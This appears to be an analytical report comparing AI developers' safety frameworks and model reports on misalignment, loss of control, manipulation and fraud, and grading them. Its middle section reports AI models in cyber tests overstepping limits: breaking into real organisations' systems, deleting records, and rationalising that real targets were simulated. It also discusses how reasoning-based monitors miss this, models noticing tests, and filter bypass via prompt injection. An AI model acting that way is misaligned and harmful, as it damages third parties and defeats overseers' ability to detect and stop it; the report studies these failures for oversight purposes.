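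Meta now has limits of the kind that xAI dropped. It gives two illustrative figures, which it may revise: a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK and at most 50 per cent on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the MASK score is the share of answers that are not lies, Meta would accept a model that lied in up to 60 per cent of its answers, more than xAI's old limit allowed. But Meta uses the scores alongside its capability tests, and applies the limits only once a model has reached a checkpoint.

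### Frameworks with little or nothing on misalignment

METR's December 2025 survey records loss of control for only one of the other second-tier developers, Naver. The closest categories are Microsoft's advanced autonomy and Amazon's automated AI research, which cover what work a model can do, not whether people could still stop it. NVIDIA and G42 have no threshold for deceptive alignment or loss of control.

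Cohere left out autonomy on the grounds that the research was still immature. That reason became harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents harmed real organisations without anyone intending it.

### Break-ins during safety tests

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises supplied by Irregular, which later tested Astra. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

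In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, Anthropic added a fourth incident. The outcomes were:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, downloaded user data and deleted records. It had recognised that the company was real.
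- An internal research model broke into the systems of outside organisations and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Cyber rules address this kind of damage, but nobody had asked the models to attack these organisations. The first three incidents required only basic techniques, so a model with capabilities well below most developers' cyber thresholds could cause this harm. The outcome depended on how the model responded to evidence that its targets were real.

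Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had good grounds for this view because the instructions were false, the models kept to their assigned tasks, and the most recent model eventually stopped by itself.

By September Anthropic had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 given the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic called this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and found that the model had acted recklessly to complete its task.

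The September account is more convincing for Mythos 5, because the experiments tested its stated belief. The case is weaker for Opus 4.7, which assumed that the real company was part of the exercise and attacked much less often when investigators added clues that it had no authorisation. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first seemed, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

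The UK AI Security Institute found related behaviour with a different test setup, so the misconfiguration was not the whole problem. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

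None of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September fits the definition of deceptive alignment. The company found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. People did not permanently lose control either, but throughout each run, a model was doing serious harm without its developer knowing.

### Would any framework have caught them?

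A framework could have helped by requiring safer test conditions or a test that revealed the behaviour before it harmed anyone. The table shows how each developer's current rules would apply to incidents like these, whichever company's model was involved.

| Framework | Closest rule | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4 | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Probably not; it requires a report, not safer test conditions |
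| Google 3.1 | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Unclear; a test might not count as high-risk internal use |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of High cyber models | Unclear; a test might not count as large-scale use |
| Meta 2 | Example limit on Agent Misalignment | Possibly, if the test resembled the incidents |
| xAI, June 2026 | Tests of agents in controlled environments | Unclear; no result requires a particular response |

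Anthropic's experience shows the limits of reporting. Its August Risk Report covered Mythos 5, and one of the report's claims relied on tests of the models' behaviour. In September, Anthropic disclosed that nothing in its pre-release audit had indicated misalignment this severe. The audit had included no exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. This weakens the support that behavioural tests can give to the argument that catastrophic sabotage is unlikely, though it doesn't refute the argument.

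As written, OpenAI's rule is the most relevant because it connects cyber ability with misalignment. It did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Both changes go beyond version 2 of the framework.

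Meta's 50 per cent limit offers the best chance of an early warning. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents as a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time and would have passed. But Anthropic built its test after the incidents, and Meta's test is different, so it might not have found the problem. The results also suggest that 50 per cent is far too lenient for agents that can reach real systems.

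Google's and OpenAI's thresholds, and most of Meta's, mainly cover models that hide what they are doing, whereas the models in these incidents acted openly and nobody was watching closely enough. Monitoring would have helped, depending on the type. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Google's example of a safeguard is chain-of-thought monitoring, which also relies on a model's written reasoning.

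The break-ins affected a handful of organisations and fell far short of causing thousands of deaths, so a developer could argue that they are outside the scope of a framework meant for catastrophes. But the same recklessness in a more capable model with wider access could do much more damage. Whatever the size of the harm, the incidents also showed that the dangerous-capability tests frameworks require as a precaution need rules of their own, because developers often switch off safeguards to run them. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as planned. A framework could require a developer to confirm that isolation, tell the model which systems it may attack and monitor every run as it happens.

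### Grades

The table shows grades for both domains on the 0 to 4 scale as of December 2026. The grades for Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere come from METR's December 2025 survey, which predates Microsoft's February 2026 revision.

| Developer | Deceptive alignment | Loss of control | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 4 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
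| Anthropic | At least 3 | At least 3 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 |
| Naver | 0 | At least 1 | AI Safety Framework |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
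| NVIDIA | 0 | 0 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, August 2025 |
| G42 | 0 | 0 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Magic | 0 | 0 | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Cohere | 0 | 0 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |

Anthropic's threshold gets a 3 in both columns because a model that sabotaged the training of its successors would also weaken people's control over them. The company's promise to report doesn't raise the grade to a 4, although its published argument is unusually detailed. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also covers sabotage and loss of control, and could support a higher grade if its tiers require a response.

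Meta's score of 4 for loss of control applies to evaluation and monitoring. Containment and the gradual erosion of human oversight would each get a 2, because Meta is still working out how to assess them. OpenAI's score of 2 understates its practical safeguards, since its cyber threshold already triggers protection against misaligned models. But the Preparedness Framework sets no firm requirement for a model that is dangerous because it is deceptive and has not reached High in any tracked category.

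## Judging lists that include manipulation and ordinary product harms

Harmful manipulation, like the break-ins during safety tests, can seem out of place in a framework for catastrophes because it tends to work slowly and through people's own decisions. Cohere and NVIDIA go further and list everyday product harms, such as biased hiring tools. These extra entries can make it harder to notice which catastrophic risks are missing, so a longer list is not always better.

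### Manipulation leaves OpenAI's list and returns

OpenAI made persuasion one of its four tracked categories in December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. By then, its recent models had risen to "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

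The same revision stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, so a model rated medium for persuasion would not have crossed any threshold even if OpenAI had kept the category. But with the category in place, OpenAI would have continued to test models for persuasion under the framework, and outsiders might have learned if a later model had reached "high".

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers manipulation again, defining it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and giving influence operations and election interference as examples. Manipulation is the only one of the four domains for which OpenAI does not yet estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. When OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it reviews the risk tiers for each category, but manipulation has no tiers.

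OpenAI has a reasonable argument for relying on monitoring after release. An influence operation may use many accounts over several weeks, and that pattern appears only once people are using the model. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the company with regular reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted, so the monitoring does take place. However, monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it doesn't cover models that people download and run on their own computers.

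### Google's exploratory level and xAI's borrowed sentence

Google added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that the new level put into practice Google's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. The definition doesn't name the contexts. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google said it had developed new tests involving human participants.

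Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the same definition and still calls the level exploratory. Google slightly raised the security it recommends for model weights, but it did the same for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, so the change doesn't suggest a new view of manipulation. Google argues against more burdensome security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. It introduced a lower, tracked level for CBRN weapons but not for manipulation.

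Despite the "exploratory" label, a model that reached Google's manipulation level would need a safety case before release under the current rules, just as it would if it reached a cyber level. Version 3.0 exempted the exploratory misalignment levels from Google's rules on acceptable risk, but it did not exempt manipulation.

xAI's framework of June 2026 describes manipulation in almost exactly Google's words, as the risk of "models with high manipulative capabilities potentially being misused", although it credits the EU Code for the terminology. xAI's general promises to analyse every identified risk apply to manipulation too, but the framework has no section on it and names no test or safeguard for it. xAI already measures deception and sycophancy under loss of control, and it could have explained how those tests bear on manipulation.

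The developers' definitions cover different conduct. Google's level covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", such as a long conversation in which a chatbot talks someone out of voting. OpenAI's examples are mostly organised campaigns, and NVIDIA's are influence operations, disinformation and the erosion of democratic values. If a government used a model to write 10,000 fake news articles, the campaign would fit OpenAI's and NVIDIA's definitions better than Google's, because the readers would never interact with the model.

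### Small effects and large audiences

Manipulation is hard to test partly because a tiny effect can matter if it reaches enough people. If a chatbot with 10 million users persuaded one extra user in 200 to change their vote, it would change 50,000 votes, which could decide a close election.

This would be hard to detect in a trial. If 10 per cent of people would have changed their minds anyway and 10.5 per cent do so after using the chatbot, researchers would need about 58,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Monitoring might also miss the effect, because it would be spread across millions of ordinary conversations.

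Large effects are much easier to detect. If the chatbot doubled the share of people who changed their minds, from 10 to 20 per cent, about 200 people in each group would be enough. A developer could therefore set a firm threshold for models that are far more persuasive than other sources, and rely on monitoring for smaller effects. The main difficulty would be making the test realistic, since a volunteer discussing an invented policy may be easier to persuade than a voter discussing their own taxes. The results would need to be interpreted cautiously, but this doesn't justify leaving the threshold undefined.

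### What Cohere lists for its business customers

Cohere (2025) rates four harms in version 1.0 of its framework, each in a workplace setting.

| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
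| Child sexual abuse material | An employee misusing a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user seeking code for cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere judges severity differently from the leading developers. It gives child sexual abuse material the highest rating because of the extreme harm to each child, without requiring a minimum number of victims. It also treats excessive caution as a possible harm. For example, a model that refused to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones could disadvantage applicants who don't write in English.

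Cohere gives commercial and scientific reasons for this list. Its customers in banking, health care and government already have to meet safety and security rules, so it prioritizes "mitigating risks most salient to enterprises". When it announced the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks". In the framework, Cohere limits its launch checks to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It also objects that research on biological risk had not systematically compared language models with tools such as the internet, and had considered access to information but not the other steps an attacker would need.

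The objection about comparisons was stronger in February 2025 than it is now, because other developers have since reported uplift studies that include such comparisons. The objection about the remaining steps still applies, since success in a test of one step is weak evidence about an attacker's chance of completing them all. But that is a reason to be cautious about the size of the risk, whereas Cohere has used it to leave the risk out.

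Cohere gives malicious use low ratings on the assumption that employers control what their staff do with the model, which is plausible for an internal tool. Cohere accepts that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile, but it publishes no ratings for that use. When customers run a model on their own premises, Cohere has no access to their data and relies on them to monitor how the model is used. Monitoring by the developer, OpenAI's preferred answer to manipulation, would not work in those deployments.

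Before launch, Cohere requires a new model to show "no significant regressions" compared with its earlier models. This simple rule covers security as well as performance, but it sets no absolute standard. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 10 per cent of tasks, and the rate rises by half a percentage point with each new version, too little to count as significant. If Cohere compared each version only with the one before, the rate could reach 13 per cent after six releases without any version failing. A model that became much more useful to weapon makers might also pass, because the rule applies to declines and this would be a new ability.

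Naver and G42 don't share this approach. METR's entries for both companies describe severe risks, such as biological weapons, and not everyday product harms.

### One score for bias and weapons

NVIDIA's framework lists at-scale discrimination and manipulation alongside cyber offence and CBRN weapons. Simkin and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to compare very different hazards, so they score all of them with one formula:

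Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four factors is worth 0.5, 1 or 2. For example, a permanent harm scores 2 for duration and a temporary one scores 0.5. Total scores can range from 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 to 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

The ratings below are invented, but they follow NVIDIA's categories.

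| Hazard | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Medium: 3 | Intermittent 1 + rapid 1 = 2 | Latent fault 2 + uniform 1 = 3 | 18 |
| Biased résumé summaries | High: 4 | Intermittent 1 + gradual 0.5 = 1.5 | Hard to detect 1 + uniform 1 = 2 | 12 |
| Help with a biological weapon | Very low: 1 | Permanent 2 + rapid 1 = 3 | Hard to detect 1 + random 2 = 3 | 9 |

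A team that worked down this ranking would deal with the weapon last. Even if the weapon scored 16, the maximum for a very unlikely hazard, it would still rank below insecure code. The formula would also lower the weapon's score from 9 to 7.5 if better disease surveillance made an attack easy to detect, although detection wouldn't reverse the deaths that had already occurred.

NVIDIA's own sample gives disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of the published values can produce. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The sample then lowers the score to 5 to account for controls that block harmful prompts, limit the rate of requests and watermark the output. Those controls suit a service that NVIDIA runs, but people who download a model can switch some of them off. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that downloadable models offer fewer chances to reduce risk.

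#### Adding the size of the harm

An obvious fix is to multiply each hazard's probability by the damage it would do. Suppose insecure code leads to 100 breaches a year that cost $200,000 each, or $20 million, and biased summaries cost 2,000 applicants $5,000 each, or $10 million. Suppose also that a biological attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, so the expected toll is ten deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the expected harm from an attack is $100 million a year, which moves it from last place to first.

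But the ranking depends almost entirely on this probability, which nobody knows precisely and experts could dispute by a factor of 100. If it were 1 in 10 million, the expected harm would be $1 million and the weapon would rank last again.

A separate cut-off for severity avoids this problem. For example, a developer could remove any hazard from the common ranking if it had a credible chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, the number used in California's SB 53. The developer would then need to give that hazard its own threshold, test and required response, however unlikely it seemed.

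| Hazard | Common score only | With a severity cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | First | First in the ranking, unless a flaw could cause mass casualties |
| Biased résumé summaries | Second | Second in the ranking |
| Help with a biological weapon | Third | Outside the ranking, with its own threshold and response |

The exception for insecure code matters because the same kind of mistake could expose a shop's mailing list or disable a region's ambulance service. The cut-off should therefore apply to the worst credible outcome in a particular setting, not to the type of hazard. It also doesn't rank harms that fall just below it, such as a fault that kills 40 people at a time, so the common score is still useful for those.

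NVIDIA has a partial substitute for a cut-off. Before scoring any hazard, it places each model in one of five categories based on the model's capabilities, autonomy and intended use. A committee must approve any model in the top category, and it could notice a catastrophic hazard that the formula had ranked last. But NVIDIA can move a model down a category by using technical restrictions to keep it within tested conditions, and the head of a business unit then approves it instead.

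The company's August 2025 statement that it is not developing frontier models is also becoming dated. NVIDIA (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model released in June 2026, as "frontier-scale". That phrase may refer only to size, and NVIDIA's framework reserves "frontier" for models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a model just behind the leaders would not qualify. But the framework also puts models with a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities" in the top category, and that description seems to fit a general-purpose language model.

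### Fraud as a borderline case

Meta lists large-scale fraud among its catastrophic cyber outcomes, as Cyber 3. In its scenario, a model makes scams much cheaper or faster by automating choosing victims, inventing personas, building trust over time and moving the money. The abilities it describes include managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help.

Scams could cause very large total losses even if each loss is modest. If 200,000 people lost $5,000 each, the damage would be $1 billion, the amount SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. But SB 53 counts damage in a single incident, and these would be 200,000 separate crimes. At $5,000 per victim, the scams would need 40 million victims to cause $200 billion in damage, which is on the scale of OpenAI's severity criterion.

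Fraud also fits Meta's own criteria awkwardly. Criminals ran scams long before AI, so AI-enabled fraud is new only in its scale and cost, which is enough under Meta's rule. The timing criterion is harder to meet, because a scam that depends on weeks of building trust is not instantaneous, and banks sometimes recover the money. Meta uses processes outside its framework to handle other harms that unfold gradually or can be partly repaired. It could reply that laundered money is usually gone for good, but it could say much the same about some of the harms it leaves out.

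Still, including fraud was a sensible choice. Fraud is easier to measure than a change in political opinion because investigators can count victims and dollars. It also overlaps with manipulation, since a scammer's main task is to win someone's trust and change what they do. Meta has no manipulation domain, but its fraud threshold covers one of the forms of manipulation whose harm is easiest to count. A Meta model that could persuade thousands of pensioners not to vote would therefore not reach a threshold, though one that could defraud them of their savings could.

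### Is a broad list better?

The best argument for including ordinary harms is that they are the ones an enterprise model is most likely to cause. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants may reject qualified people every day, but few of its staff will use the AI to try to build a weapon. If a framework covered only mass-casualty risks, the company would learn almost nothing from it about the product it was buying.

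Narrow frameworks can also neglect harms that AI is already causing people. Google, Meta and OpenAI all leave these harms to other policies, which is reasonable if those policies exist and outsiders can check them. But after April 2025, OpenAI's main framework no longer committed the company to testing for persuasion, and readers of that document could not tell whether the testing continued elsewhere.

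The argument against mixing is that it makes coverage look better than it is. Cohere's 19-page document sets no threshold for weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research or loss of control. But it discusses bias, abusive content, data poisoning, stolen models and many kinds of attack on its systems, so someone who counted its entries could conclude that it covers more than OpenAI's three tracked categories. Mixing also allows common harms to take priority over catastrophic ones, as in the scoring example. Cohere (2025) raises a related problem in a June guide, complaining that the word "safety" now covers fairness, misinformation, content moderation and fears about very advanced AI, which makes it hard to find solutions for any of them.

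A single document can accommodate both arguments if it treats the two kinds of harm separately. Problems arise when a developer applies the same score or launch rule to both, because hiring bias needs regular measurement and a way to compensate the people harmed, while a possible epidemic needs a limit that the developer will not cross.

A reader can tell a broad framework from a diluted one by first crossing out every harm that could not cause mass casualties or enormous losses. This doesn't mean that the crossed-out harms matter less. The reader can then grade what is left on the 0 to 4 scale and check whether the framework would still require action on a rare catastrophe scored as unlikely.

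| Framework | What is left | Does a rare catastrophe still require action? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with thresholds | Yes, if the model could contribute substantially to it | Broad |
| NVIDIA | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, without thresholds | Only if the committee notices it | Diluted |
| Cohere | The most serious forms of malware, without a threshold | No | Diluted |

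Meta passes easily because its framework would lose little if it dropped fraud. Cohere fails, but it is open about what it leaves out, and a bank choosing a tool to summarise documents might still find its framework the most useful of the three. The malware entry in Cohere's framework is enough for a score of 1 on offensive cyber capability.

A narrow framework may leave everyday harms to another policy. The reader should then find that policy and check whether it includes a published measurement, such as the results on biased language that Cohere promises for new models, since a general reference to a company's principles is not enough.

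### Grades for manipulation

The grades are for manipulation of beliefs and public opinion, as of December 2026. The grades for Microsoft, Amazon, Naver and Magic are based on METR's December 2025 survey, which predates Microsoft's February 2026 revision.

| Developer | Manipulation | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026; 0 in Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 |
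| xAI | 1 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | 1 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, August 2025 |
| G42 | 1, disputed | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Meta | 0 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026; scaled fraud alone would get a 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 |
| Microsoft | 0 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | 0 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
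| Naver | 0 | AI Safety Framework |
| Magic | 0 | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Cohere | 0 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework 1.0, February 2025 |

No developer scores above 2. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have scored at least 3, because it had risk levels for persuasion and the company rated its models against them.

Google and OpenAI both score a 2, but Google's is much stronger. Google describes a level and requires a safety case for a model that reaches it, so its score would rise to a 4 if it stopped calling the level exploratory, while OpenAI would first have to write a threshold to get there.

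NVIDIA names several benchmarks for manipulation, but they don't raise its grade. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and FEVER tests fact-checking. Neither measures whether a model can change people's minds, which a skilled manipulator can do with true statements. G42's grade is disputed because METR and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* interpret its framework differently.

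Some of the zeros may understate what companies do, because the grades record only what a developer has promised in its published framework. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere have signed the EU Code, so they must assess manipulation for any model the Code covers.

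## Checking whether a listed risk was tested

A coverage grade reflects what a developer has promised, so a developer can earn a 4 without running the test. To find out whether the developer ran it, a reader has to compare the framework with the report on a recent model, which the company may call a system card, a model card or an evaluation report.

### From the list to the record

The reader starts with the framework that was in force when the model was released and, for each risk it lists, looks in the model's report for a test, a result and a conclusion that refers to a threshold. Results, like the risks in the frameworks, may appear under another heading. For example, Meta reports its tests of automated AI research under loss of control.

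It also matters whether the model's safeguards were on. A capability test measures what a model can do, so testers should run it on a version that doesn't refuse, while a refusal test measures how often the finished product declines harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.8 refused so many biology and chemistry questions that Meta left it out of a capability comparison. Those refusals are reassuring about ordinary customers, but they don't show what someone could learn from the model after getting past its safeguards.

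Refusal rates also depend on how hard the testers try. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's input filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology requests, and 20 per cent when testers added prompt injection, which is text written to mislead the system.

The last check is to compare the date of the model card with the model's release date. Grok 4 was already public on 17 July (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*), but xAI's card for it is dated 20 August, so outsiders had no results to check for more than a month.

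### Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1

Meta promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its reports would give test results, the reasons for each release and the limits of the tests. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers all three domains on the framework's main list. Outside organisations wrote many of the tests, but Meta ran most of them itself.

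| Listed risk | One of the main tests | Result | Meta's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Virology Capabilities Test, on solving laboratory problems | 52.0% | High risk before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
| Cyber 1, breaking into networks | CyScenarioBench, from Irregular | 1 of 10 scenarios, completed once in 20 attempts | For cyber as a whole: cannot rule out high risk before safeguards, moderate or lower after |
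| Cyber 2, finding and exploiting flaws | CyberGym | 59.0% of 1,507 tasks | As above |
| Cyber 3, large-scale fraud | Simulated scam conversations, from Charlemagne Labs | 5.1 out of 100 | As above |
| Loss of control, through faster AI research | AIRS-Bench | 0.77, where 1 matches the best published human results | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control, through evading monitors | SHADE-Arena, on completing a hidden task while monitored | 6.8% | Moderate or lower |

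Meta used refusal rates properly in its biological testing. It first tested a version without refusal training and kept the high-risk rating it had given the previous model. It then tested the finished system, which refused 97.7 per cent of BioTIER requests, and 96.8 per cent under a standard set of attacks. The framework requires 80 and 40 per cent respectively.

The cyber tests match their thresholds less closely. Cyber 2 concerns undiscovered flaws, but CyberGym gives the model a description of a known flaw to reproduce. Meta therefore calls CyberGym a proxy and added a second test, ExploitGym, which covers turning known flaws into working attacks. The fraud test is the weakest match because it measures how well a model keeps up a deception with one sceptical simulated victim, while Meta's scenario also involves running thousands of accounts and moving the money. Meta acknowledges that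 persuasive conversation isn't the main limit on fraud today.

For loss of control, the report describes a checkpoint that led to further tests. In April Meta announced that the first Muse Spark "does not possess the level of autonomous capability" needed to pose this risk. By July its successor had solved 24 of 42 hard software engineering tasks. This passed one of Meta's checkpoints, which is solving half the tasks. In the further tests, Meta found that the model beat expert results on 7 of 20 research tasks but was too inconsistent to automate research. Meta also writes that checkpoints inform its decisions but don't determine them, so a future model could pass more of them and still get the same rating.

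Muse Spark's improvement on the Agentic Misalignment test deserves caution. The first version took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of runs, just under the framework's illustrative limit of 50 per cent, and Muse Spark 1.1 did so in 1.1 per cent. But version 1.1's output mentioned in about 79 per cent of runs that it might be in a test, and Meta puts the rate of harmful actions in such runs at about 4 per cent. Those two figures imply an overall rate of at least 3 per cent, so they probably cover a different set of runs from the 1.1 per cent figure.

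The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* listing includes an entry, dated 5 August 2026, about a cyber test that Meta ran with Irregular. During the test, a Meta model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, gained unintended internet access and exploited a flaw in a real company's service. Agentic Misalignment tests whether an agent will do harm to reach its goal or avoid replacement, not whether it checks that its target is real. A low Agentic Misalignment score therefore proves little about the risk of such break-ins, and Meta's limit on that score is a less promising early warning of them than it seemed.

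### What xAI's card leaves out

xAI's framework of June 2026 lists four domains. Six weeks later the company, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, published xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Listed risk | Test | Result | xAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Virology Capabilities Test, without safeguards | 67.4% | Below its safety thresholds |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Refusal test run by Scale AI | 97.9% correct | Nothing about capability |
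| Offensive cyber | CyberGym, without safeguards | 79.7% | Gains mostly in defensive tasks |
| Loss of control | Honesty under pressure; sycophancy | 1.90% dishonest; 0.04% sycophantic | None about loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | None in the card | None | None |

The cyber evidence is the best of these. xAI tested the model without its safeguards and gave an unrestricted version to outside evaluators. xAI reports that the evaluators corroborated its results, but doesn't name them. It also hasn't published a cyber threshold, so readers can't tell what score would have concerned the company.

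The biological conclusion has the same problem, though less obviously. The card refers readers to the framework for the thresholds, but the June framework contains none for biological weapons. xAI also concludes that the model offers limited help to "an already-trained actor", whereas most developers focus their thresholds at least as much on people with little training.

xAI seems to have been more worried about an earlier model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post from 2025, counts xAI among four companies that said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. xAI calls Grok 4.6 its most capable model to date, yet the card doesn't explain why this one falls below the line.

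The two missing domains, loss of control and manipulation, are easier to judge. The honesty and sycophancy results are relevant to loss of control, because xAI's framework treats deception as part of that risk. But xAI also promises in the framework to test agents in controlled environments, and the card reports no such tests as evidence on loss of control. It reports nothing on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, had sections on both risks, although the company's framework didn't yet list manipulation as a domain. xAI added manipulation to the framework in June, but by August the card no longer had a section on it. The company may still run the tests privately, but a customer or regulator reading the framework would expect the card to contain more evidence than before.

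### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's fullest published evaluation covers exactly the risks listed in its framework. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested Nova Premier for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. They used automated benchmarks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, and concluded that the model was safe to release. This mix is better than benchmarks alone because uplift studies measure what people can do with the model's answers.

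*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) updates Amazon's evidence. Its CBRN chart gives the model's best result across three reasoning settings, which is the right choice for judging the most a model could do. The chart shows one chemistry test twice, once for accuracy and once for "deflection", or declining to answer, so a high bar is worrying for accuracy but reassuring for deflection.

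The February 2026 version of Microsoft's framework has an appendix of capability thresholds, with headings for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's grades of 0 for loss of control and manipulation were based on METR's 2025 survey. Under the newer version, both should be at least 1.

Microsoft's model cards contain the evidence to compare with that list. The *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* describes a model built to find and repair flaws in code. When Microsoft added it to a larger system of several models, the system's CyberGym score rose from 88.4 to 95.95 per cent. This is good news for defenders, as Microsoft says, but finding flaws is also one of the abilities that cyber thresholds describe. The score measures the whole system rather than this model alone, and it has no bearing on the other four risks.

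For those, the reader has to turn to a more general model, such as the one described in Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*. The reader has to search the card for each of the five headings separately, since a threshold in the framework doesn't mean that a result exists.

### The same scores and different conclusions

This section uses OpenAI as the comparison from among the leading developers. For cybersecurity, its system card for Astra documents every step from testing to the Critical rating. The card covers tests by OpenAI's experts and by Irregular, including the 38 per cent success rate in Irregular's tests. The link between test and threshold is weaker for self-improvement.

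Meta's report gives biology scores for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI didn't measure these scores itself. Comparing them with Meta's and xAI's own results shows how much the conclusions depend on the company.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 67.4% | 52.1% |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice knowledge | 89.0% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
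| CyberGym | 59.0% | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| Cybench, practice hacking contests | 92.9% | Not reported | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 0.8% | Not reported | 14.8% |

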